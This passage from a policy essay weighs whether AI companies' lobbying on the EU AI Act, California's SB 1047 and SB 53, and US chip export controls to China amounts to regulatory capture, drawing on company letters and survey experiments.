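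A system of tiers would have answered much of that objection, because the heaviest duties would have fallen on OpenAI and Google before they reached Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Companies that hoped to reach the top tier, or feared that officials would lower the threshold, still had a commercial reason to oppose it. The argument also left out the many European companies that build products on other people's models. If model developers had no duties, those companies would have had to answer for the risks of systems they could not inspect.

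Negotiators agreed on binding rules on 8 December. A few days later, President Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced. In February 2024, after the member states had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and released its strongest model only as a closed service. Mistral's concern for European independence may still have been sincere, since a young company needs money and customers. But the French government had treated one company's commercial plans as a matter of European sovereignty, and those plans changed within three months.

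### What the Act required

The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it; adopt a policy for complying with copyright law; publish a summary of the training data |
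| Provider of a free, open-weight model | Only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | All the general duties, plus testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had passed in late 2023. Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice, which preserved part of what the three governments wanted. But the duties are binding, and the Commission can fine companies that ignore them, though the Act does not require a licence.

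### Would licences have protected the leading companies?

To show that Altman's proposal was an attempt at capture, a critic must show that licensing would keep out competitors, that OpenAI wanted licensing for that reason, and that the government did what OpenAI wanted.

The people who proposed licences acknowledged that licensing could keep competitors out. At the Senate hearing, Altman warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus then warned of regulatory capture, and Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they are supposed to watch. Hawley suggested letting people harmed by AI sue its makers instead.

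*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), written by academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discussed requiring a licence to release a powerful model, similar to approval for a new drug. The paper also considered requiring a licence to develop one, because thieves could steal a model or its maker could use it internally before release. It argued that licences were justified only for the riskiest work and would be too heavy a burden on the models of 2023.

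Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulators who know less than the companies they oversee are vulnerable to capture. They suggested rotating staff between roles and requiring officials to wait before taking jobs in the industry. They also said that regulation can strengthen established companies even when regulators are competent, and proposed subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. They were writing for themselves, not their employers. They lost nothing by admitting the danger, but someone who wanted regulation to keep out competitors would have little reason to propose helping smaller ones comply.

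The number of competitors a licence would have excluded depends on the threshold. Start-ups far below it would have been unaffected, and a company able to pay for a training run above it could probably afford the paperwork. Developers of very capable open-weight models would have had more trouble, because revoking a licence has little effect once the weights are public. Future start-ups might also have had trouble, since computing power gets cheaper and more companies would cross a fixed threshold every year. Altman said the threshold might even have to come down as algorithms improved.

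OpenAI's motive is uncertain. Altman's October 2022 email shows that he wanted to make it harder for competitors to raise money, but no published document connects licensing with that aim. When Booker asked about concentration in the industry, Altman saw danger in having few leading developers, but also a benefit, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. A regulator could sincerely agree with that, but it also suits OpenAI, which is one of those developers.

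Congress never passed a licensing law, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard the proposal did not lead to capture. The testing duty that OpenAI proposed to the NTIA in early 2024 would have been a weaker barrier than a licence. Altman's proposal may have been a sincere attempt to get powerful models regulated, or an easy way to look responsible when Congress was unlikely to act. Either explanation fits the record better than a determined campaign to shut out competitors does.

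### Did extinction push present harms aside?

Kayser-Bril, of the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, sets out the distraction argument in full. In early 2023, politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the AI Act threatened the companies' profits. Executives then stressed future catastrophes, which made present harms look small and the companies seem like the only ones able to control the technology. Politicians adopted the new emphasis, and the rules on present harms became weaker. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked.

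The companies did have an interest in shifting attention away from current harms. An essay in The Wire Science argues that warning about a hypothetical threat takes less sacrifice than fixing harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* also urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, though they do not sell AI models.

There is much less evidence that companies used warnings about extinction to weaken the AI Act. In the documents TIME described, OpenAI talked about overregulation, its own safety measures and the usefulness of its products. The companies and governments that opposed binding rules that autumn talked about competitiveness. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counted capture tactics in press coverage of the EU talks and three AI summits, and found that the dominant narratives were about red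 tape and rules stifling innovation. A public campaign about extinction could still have influenced officials without appearing in lobbying papers.

Kayser-Bril's best example is Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. In September 2023 she repeated the words of the extinction statement, then praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. He says she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later. But this sequence does not show that one caused the other, and the final Act kept strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and added duties for models. Negotiators did exempt some systems that only assist human decisions. OpenAI had asked for an exemption of that kind in September 2022, eight months before the extinction statement, so ordinary lobbying is a simpler explanation for that change.

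### Testing the distraction argument on the public

The argument also assumes that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

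The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

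Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms compared with the control group. If the distraction argument were right, these numbers would be negative. The p-values are corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

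| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive. The only negative one just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true", which three survey experiments cannot establish.

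Other research also suggests that warnings about extinction are not especially effective at alarming the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that concern rose when messages dealt with nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They report that messages focused on extinction had not produced lasting public pressure.

These results do not show how legislators behave. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly at once, but a committee with limited hours and staff has to divide its time between them. Participants read a few headlines once, while officials heard from executives for months, often in private. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks and, in one experiment, asked about their support for AI policies. Those answers would have been closer to a legislator's choices, but the article's main text reports only the ratings.

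A direct test would compare how much time legislators gave to present and future harms before and after the spring of 2023. The Senate hearing of 16 May, held after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, offers one small piece of evidence. The senators asked mostly about elections, copyright, jobs, privacy and children. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman replied about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said only that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction in either reply, which suggests that he was not trying to distract the Senate with it.

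## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: one law, many companies

In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models, and nearly every kind of AI company took a public position on it. Because they all responded to the same proposal within a few months, their letters can be compared with what each company stood to gain or lose. The comparison is rough because Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, kept changing the text. Meta wrote in June and Andreessen Horowitz on 2 August, but OpenAI wrote on 21 August, after Wiener had made his largest concessions.

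### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, if the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said no public model was yet that large.

The bill required developers of such models to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. They also had to assess whether a model could cause "critical harm" before releasing it, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The June text, printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million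 in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed serious crimes on its own. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, also lists yearly audits and a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to check customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

The state's attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing developers for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for repeat violations. A court could also have ordered a developer to shut a model down. The bill did not require a licence. Early versions let the attorney general seek penalties before anyone had been harmed and required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

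Wiener made substantial concessions. In June he dropped a clause that covered cheaper models with similar abilities, and added the $100 million threshold. In August he removed the perjury clause, dropped a planned regulatory office called the Frontier Model Division, and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

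### What the companies wrote

In July Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. A month later Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill the same day. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had sent Wiener a 14-page legal critique. The table compares these letters with Meta's, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, and with a post by Elon Musk on X.

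| Company | How it earned money from AI | AI danger it named | What it expected from the bill | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Selling access to closed models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Slower innovation; engineers and founders leaving California | Federal rules instead |
| Anthropic, July | Selling access to closed models | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI acting destructively on its own | Rigid rules that might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes | Liability after a catastrophe, with few penalties before one |
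| Anthropic, August | Selling access to closed models | Serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years | More good than harm, though it was not certain | Restrained enforcement |
| Meta, June | Advertising; it published open-weight models | None in particular, though it shared the aim of safe development | Fewer open models and less competition from small businesses | Agreed safety tests before legal duties |
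| Andreessen Horowitz, August | Investing in nearly 100 AI companies | Weapons and cyberattacks, which it said existing law already covered | Costs for start-ups and an advantage for closed models | Penalties for the people who misuse AI |
| Elon Musk, August | Selling access to xAI's models | A potential risk to the public | Anger from some people | That California pass it |

Google also warned lawmakers that California would become one of the world's worst places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open development, also opposed the bill. The Markup points out that Microsoft, Google and Meta said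 little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections, although employees of OpenAI and Google had publicly asked for such protections that June. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow them.

Few of the opponents denied that AI could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI supported the bill's focus on safe development and listed the same weapons that the bill did, but argued that federal agencies should deal with them because they were matters of national security. NetChoice (2024), a trade group whose members then included Google and Meta, went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical" in a joint letter asking the governor for a veto. Three months earlier, Google DeepMind had published its own framework for assessing such dangers. This contrast may only show that trade groups write in the bluntest terms their members will tolerate, but it is a reason to read their letters alongside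 those of the companies.

### Did the large companies want a barrier?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though it should have appealed to them if large developers talk about catastrophic risk to keep out competitors. The safety plans and audits it required were mostly fixed costs, which weigh least on the largest companies. Chamber of Progress (2024), a trade group that large technology companies help to fund, argued in April that the bill would entrench the biggest developers because it treated new versions of their existing models more leniently than models built from scratch. A group of House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also worried that the bill would cement the dominance of large AI companies.

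OpenAI's opposition is the hardest to reconcile with the capture theory, because Altman had asked Congress to require licenses only 15 months earlier. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointed out that his bill was less invasive than the licensing Altman had recommended. One can still argue that OpenAI wanted a federal barrier to entry, but nobody can test this because Congress never voted on such a rule. The simpler reading is that OpenAI favored rules while they were distant and opposed one that was about to bind it, as it had with the EU's AI Act.

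OpenAI's only substantive objection was that states should not regulate frontier models. It proposed no changes to the bill's text, although it had talked to Wiener's staff for months. A patchwork of state laws is a real drawback, and Anthropic also thought federal regulation would be better in theory. But in the same month, OpenAI supported another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content. This was consistent with OpenAI's letter, which left room for state laws on deepfakes. That division between state and federal matters was convenient for OpenAI, however, because it left the states a labelling rule much like the one the company had preferred in Brussels.

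### Why start-ups opposed a bill that exempted them

Hardly any start-up was going to spend the $100 million on training that would bring a model under SB 1047, yet start-ups and their investors were among the bill's loudest critics. Some of their claims contradicted its text. Founders who signed the Y Combinator letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but the perjury clause applied to people who lied to the state about their models, as Wiener replied.

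The bill's June text placed its duties on whoever first trained a covered model or retrained one on a very large scale, though Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified one "in any way" would be subject to the law. The lower threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations applied only to retraining a model the bill already covered, but the firm cited three existing models above it as a sign that the bill would soon reach many start-ups. Those models were GPT-4, one of Google's Gemini models and Meta's Llama 3.1, none of which was made by a start-up.

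The critics were right that the bill could have hurt start-ups indirectly. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the bill held the original developer responsible for the modified copies. Meta might have decided that it could comply safely only by not publishing its models. Its Llama 3.1 was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the bill's threshold, but later versions could easily have crossed it. Start-ups that could not afford to train their own models would then have lost access to free ones. Investors would also have lost, including Andreessen Horowitz, which described itself as a leading investor in both start-ups and open-source developers.

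People without that commercial interest made the same argument. Mozilla (2024), which is owned by a non-profit foundation, wrote to Wiener with the research group EleutherAI and the company Hugging Face about the effect on open-source developers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told a Y Combinator audience that open-weight models help smaller companies compete. Even if they were right, the bill could still have been a good one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported it, told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a company from publishing a model, the company should have been stopped. Whether he was right depends on how dangerous the next models were, and the start-ups had no special knowledge of that.

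The campaign was also less spontaneous than it looked. In the summer, an open letter by Andreessen Horowitz predicted "a downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses (quoted in Fortune, 2024). *Open Letter*, an online petition for a veto that collected signatures in September, repeats 26 consecutive words from that passage. The signers may well have agreed with every word, but the two letters should not count as independent opinions.

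### Which explanation fits best

The next table sorts seven companies and investors by four simple explanations of their behavior. It leaves out Microsoft, which was less openly opposed than the others, and the AI Alliance, which overlaps with Meta.

| Explanation | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers back rules that keep out competitors, and smaller companies oppose them | Anthropic, Musk, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
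| Companies oppose rules that apply to them and ignore rules that do not | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Anthropic, Musk, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| Companies that sell closed models back the bill, and those that publish or depend on open ones oppose it | Anthropic, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | OpenAI, Google (Musk is unclear, since xAI had published one model's weights) |
| Companies oppose any rule that would cost them money, directly or through the models they rely on | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Anthropic, Musk |

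The last explanation fits best, matching five of the seven cases. But it has an unfair advantage because almost any opponent of a law can point to some cost, and with only seven cases, one changed position would alter the ranking. The table is more useful for ruling out explanations. A simple wish for barriers to entry cannot explain why three of the largest developers opposed the bill, and the direct cost of compliance cannot explain why the start-ups opposed it.

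### Anthropic and Musk

Anthropic and OpenAI earned money in the same way but reached different conclusions. Their disagreement is hard to explain by market position, though Anthropic had commercial reasons for its view.

In its July letter, Anthropic mostly asked for a weaker bill. It wanted companies to decide what went into their safety plans and the state to enforce only honesty about those plans, except where a catastrophe was imminent. It also asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division and the checks on cloud customers, to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and to require secure storage of a dangerous model's weights instead of deletion. Each change would have lowered costs for Anthropic or for Amazon and Google, cloud companies that had invested in it. Anthropic said it would not support the bill as it stood.

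What remained of the bill would have suited Anthropic, which had published the industry's first policy of this kind and had already applied it to two product launches. A law requiring such policies would have required little extra work from the company. In August it complained that some competitors had no policy and that others were vague about theirs. The former congressional staffer similarly told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do.

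The liability clause, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal, may also have suited the company. If a weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the blame even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic reasoned that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse. A company that controls access to its model can prevent misuse better than one that publishes the weights. The company did not mention open-weight models in either letter, but the clause would have been harder on Meta than on Anthropic.

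Other parts of the record are difficult to explain by self-interest. Anthropic asked legislators to let officials raise the threshold for covered models but not lower it, which would have exempted more of its future competitors. It proposed liability for itself that no other large developer wanted. Offering this would have risked little if Anthropic privately thought a catastrophe very unlikely, but it told legislators that AI systems would probably be capable of such harm in the near future. Its August letter also made enemies, including Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, who warned publicly that the company's business customers would notice its position. Anthropic could have opposed the bill without harming its reputation by repeating OpenAI's federal argument, but it wrote that Congress would probably not act in time.

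Most likely, Anthropic's leaders were sincerely more worried than OpenAI's and also shaped the bill to suit their company. Their worry helps to explain why Anthropic did not simply oppose the bill, and their commercial interest explains most of the amendments it sought.

Musk's support is easier to explain by belief than by profit. The bill would have covered xAI, which was then building one of the world's largest computing clusters and had less revenue than OpenAI or Google to pay for compliance. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz suggested on X that Musk wanted to hurt California after moving his companies out of the state, but xAI was still there, and the bill applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever it was based. Musk may have enjoyed opposing OpenAI, which he had sued again three weeks earlier, but he had also been warning about AI for a decade. Still, he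 had only written a post, so his support demanded much less of him than a detailed commitment would have.

### The veto

Newsom's reasons for the veto differed from those most companies had given him. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted much of his message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether people used a system for risky purposes. He explicitly disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, which was NetChoice's main point, and with those who thought California had no role in national security risks, which was OpenAI's.

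The veto is therefore a weak case of capture by the standard of Carpenter and Moss, who want evidence that an industry caused a policy, not just that it benefited. Most of the industry got the outcome it wanted, and Newsom also said he wanted California to remain a leader in AI. His message is not conclusive either, because a governor may prefer not to admit that lobbying influenced him. Nancy Pelosi and other California members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, which gave him a political reason unrelated to its details.

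### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and whose new start-up was backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The group nevertheless recommended transparency about safety practices, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener turned part of its report into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

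The new law was much lighter, and in most respects it resembled what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with yearly audits | Required, with the content left to the company | Required, with a list of topics but no set standards; no audits |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
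| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only | Employees only |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Remove | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Shared liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | The same, with power to raise the threshold | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue |

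Legislators had weakened SB 53 further on its way through the Assembly. They removed audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies with full duties.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without conditions and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's effort. That is a little unfair to SB 1047, since Anthropic had told Newsom in August 2024 that companies could decide the details of their own safety plans under that bill. In the same letter, Anthropic argued that transparency was not enough, because without stronger incentives in the law, companies could publish weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that break their own plans, but it left out the liability that Anthropic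 had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic may have accepted the best law it thought could pass, or it may have preferred a law that placed almost no burden on it. Its letter to legislators supports both readings. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety.

### Does the lighter rule explain the change?

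SB 53's lighter requirements explain the softer opposition better than they explain the support. In June 2024 the Assembly committee listed 21 organizations that opposed SB 1047 or opposed it unless amended, including the Flasher Barricade Association, which had no obvious stake in AI. By September 2025 the number for SB 53 was nine. The California Chamber of Commerce had written in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix SB 1047, even after the August amendments. It opposed SB 53 only if the bill was not amended, as did TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. Chamber of Progress remained opposed.

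But Anthropic was the only large developer on the official list of supporters. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz do not appear on the 2025 list at all. They were also absent from the June 2024 list, so their absence does not mean they were neutral. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones. SB 53 partly met that request by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules. If the cost of the rule alone explained companies' positions, those with similar costs should have moved about equally far, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

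The alternatives had also changed. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. In Europe, several of the same companies had just signed a code of practice with similar duties. A developer that expected some regulation had good reason to prefer California's version, as Philip Morris had preferred a special tobacco law to the FDA's ordinary powers. Other companies pushed for the federal government to override state laws.

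The trade groups also objected that SB 53 did not impose its full duties on smaller developers. The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. They said this was consistent with their position on SB 1047, although the Chamber's coalition had also warned in 2024 about that bill's effect on start-ups. Newsom's expert group had advised against thresholds based on company size, which gave the objection serious support. But dropping the revenue threshold would also have extended the duties to more of the large companies' competitors.

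## China: chip sales, DeepSeek and the argument from the race

On 6 February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan, including how to sustain American "dominance" in AI and keep burdensome requirements from holding companies back. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, published 10,068 of them. A few weeks before the request, DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Companies therefore had good reason to write about China, but the same fear of Chinese competition led them to ask for different things, some of which conflict.

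### Five requests to the White House

The table compares the submissions of OpenAI (2025), Anthropic (2025) and Google (*Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology*, 2025). It relies on passages quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* for Meta, and on the firm's own summary, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

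| Company | What it said about China | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and DeepSeek is "state-controlled" | Relief from state AI laws; a right to train on copyrighted work; chip controls on China but freer exports to friendly countries; limits on Chinese chips and models in those countries' data centers |
| Anthropic | China is working on powerful AI with military uses, and R1 answered most questions about biological weapons | Tighter chip controls and more money to enforce them; government testing of powerful models, foreign and American |
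| Google | There is a "global AI competition"; it named China only when discussing patents | "Balanced" export controls that burden American cloud companies less; federal law in place of state laws on frontier models; copyright exceptions |
| Meta | Chinese companies will set the world's standard if American open models are not available | No export controls on open models; an executive order declaring that training on copyrighted work is legal |
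| Andreessen Horowitz | China may build the most important AI if American policy neglects competitiveness | Federal instead of state regulation of models; penalties for harmful uses, not rules on development; copyright protection for developers; support for start-ups and open models |

Platformer points out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before most people had heard of DeepSeek. OpenAI's record supports this. In August 2024 it told Senator Wiener that frontier models were a matter for federal agencies. In March 2025 it gave a new reason for limiting state regulation, which was that states can enforce their laws on American companies more easily than on Chinese ones. It asked that companies joining a voluntary federal partnership get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, and cited as an example SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed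 in September 2024.

OpenAI argued that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work whatever American law says, so if American companies cannot do the same, "the race for AI is effectively over". But a company that pays for a license still gets the data, so the effect on the race depends on how much licenses would cost, which OpenAI did not estimate. The same argument could also be made against almost any American law, because Chinese developers could ignore those laws too. Platformer's author, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, called the claim of instant defeat absurd.

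The finished plan did not directly address copyright, but President Trump used the same reasoning when he presented it in July 2025. He said that developers could not be expected to pay for everything a model reads and that "China's not doing it", according to the law firm WSGR. His remark shows that the argument had reached him, but not that OpenAI's submission had persuaded him.

The audience also affected which dangers the companies named. Vice President Vance had said in Paris that February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Platformer found the word "safety" only once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and never in Meta's. OpenAI in fact used it three times, but only in the name of a government institute and in remarks about standards bodies and foreign regulators. Less than two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for safety licenses. Anthropic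 still raised its concern about biological weapons but presented it as a national security issue. It also wrote that developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security, which was more regulation than the White House had asked for.

### Who may buy the chips

The companies' sharpest disagreement was over chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped how much computing power many of them could buy. Anthropic wanted stricter limits. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic thought smugglers could use such orders to supply China.

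Anthropic also asked the government to control the H20, which Nvidia had designed to sell in China within the existing limits. The H20 is worse than the H100 at the initial training of a model but excels at generating text. Text generation now matters for training because developers improve models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. OpenAI suggested extending the controls on China to chips of this kind. But it wanted to remove the caps on chip exports to friendly countries, which it described in commercial terms as an "addressable market".

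OpenAI and Anthropic both need large numbers of chips and sell none, so a ban on chip sales to China would slow their competitors there without costing them revenue. Google, which rents out computing power and had invested in Anthropic, asked for lighter rules, so Anthropic was at least not repeating its investor's position.

Nvidia had the most to lose from export controls. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, a comment on the Diffusion Rule, described Chinese smuggling operations with documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It said some smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed the claims. The anecdotes were easy to ridicule, and a few cases could not show how many chips were getting through, which was the policy question.

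A later estimate is much higher than Anthropic's. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that is more than a million chips. They would be worth more than $23 billion at the H100 price implied by Anthropic's submission, about $23,500. This calculation is rough, and the estimate comes from one firm. Nvidia said Anthropic was exaggerating the problem, but if the estimate is even approximately right, Anthropic understated it.

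Nvidia's main argument was that sales keep China dependent on American technology, while a ban hands Chinese customers to Chinese chipmakers. This argument did not depend on the amount of smuggling. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

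According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, a month after Anthropic's submission, and allowed them again three months later. Huang and Trump later arranged for Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, which gave it a financial interest in the sales too. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

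Even so, Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, after Beijing had approved imports case by case. Each company had to keep most of its allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. Chinese-made chips had taken over the market by then, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

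Nvidia could take this as proof that it was right, since the controls may have taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers and given Chinese chipmakers time to grow. But the episode also weakens the dependence argument, because a government that rations American chips when it is allowed to buy them does not intend to become dependent on them. The outcome probably depended on Beijing's plans at least as much as on American policy, so it does not clearly support either company.

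### The rules of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that he had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that buys from Nvidia. Technopolis News reports that the company she led is under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The investigation gives outsiders a reason not to accept Nvidia's earlier denials on trust, though it doesn't prove smuggling or show what Huang knew in 2025.

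Four days after he left, the Commerce Department announced a rule that treats remote access to large amounts of computing power from advanced chips as an export. Until then, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still pay to use one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. AIAIAI.FYI dates the rule itself to 19 November and says that data center operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off their Chinese customers. By SemiAnalysis's count, companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since then.

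On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, though it still had American approval to sell it there. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls. The board's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

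By then Nvidia was giving up little, because it had sold so few H200s in China. But within a week of Huang's departure, it abandoned a policy he had defended for years, while its business remained the same. This suggests that the policy came partly from Huang's convictions as well as from the company's market position, although the smuggling investigation and the new rule had also made it harder to defend.

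### What OpenAI asked for on DeepSeek

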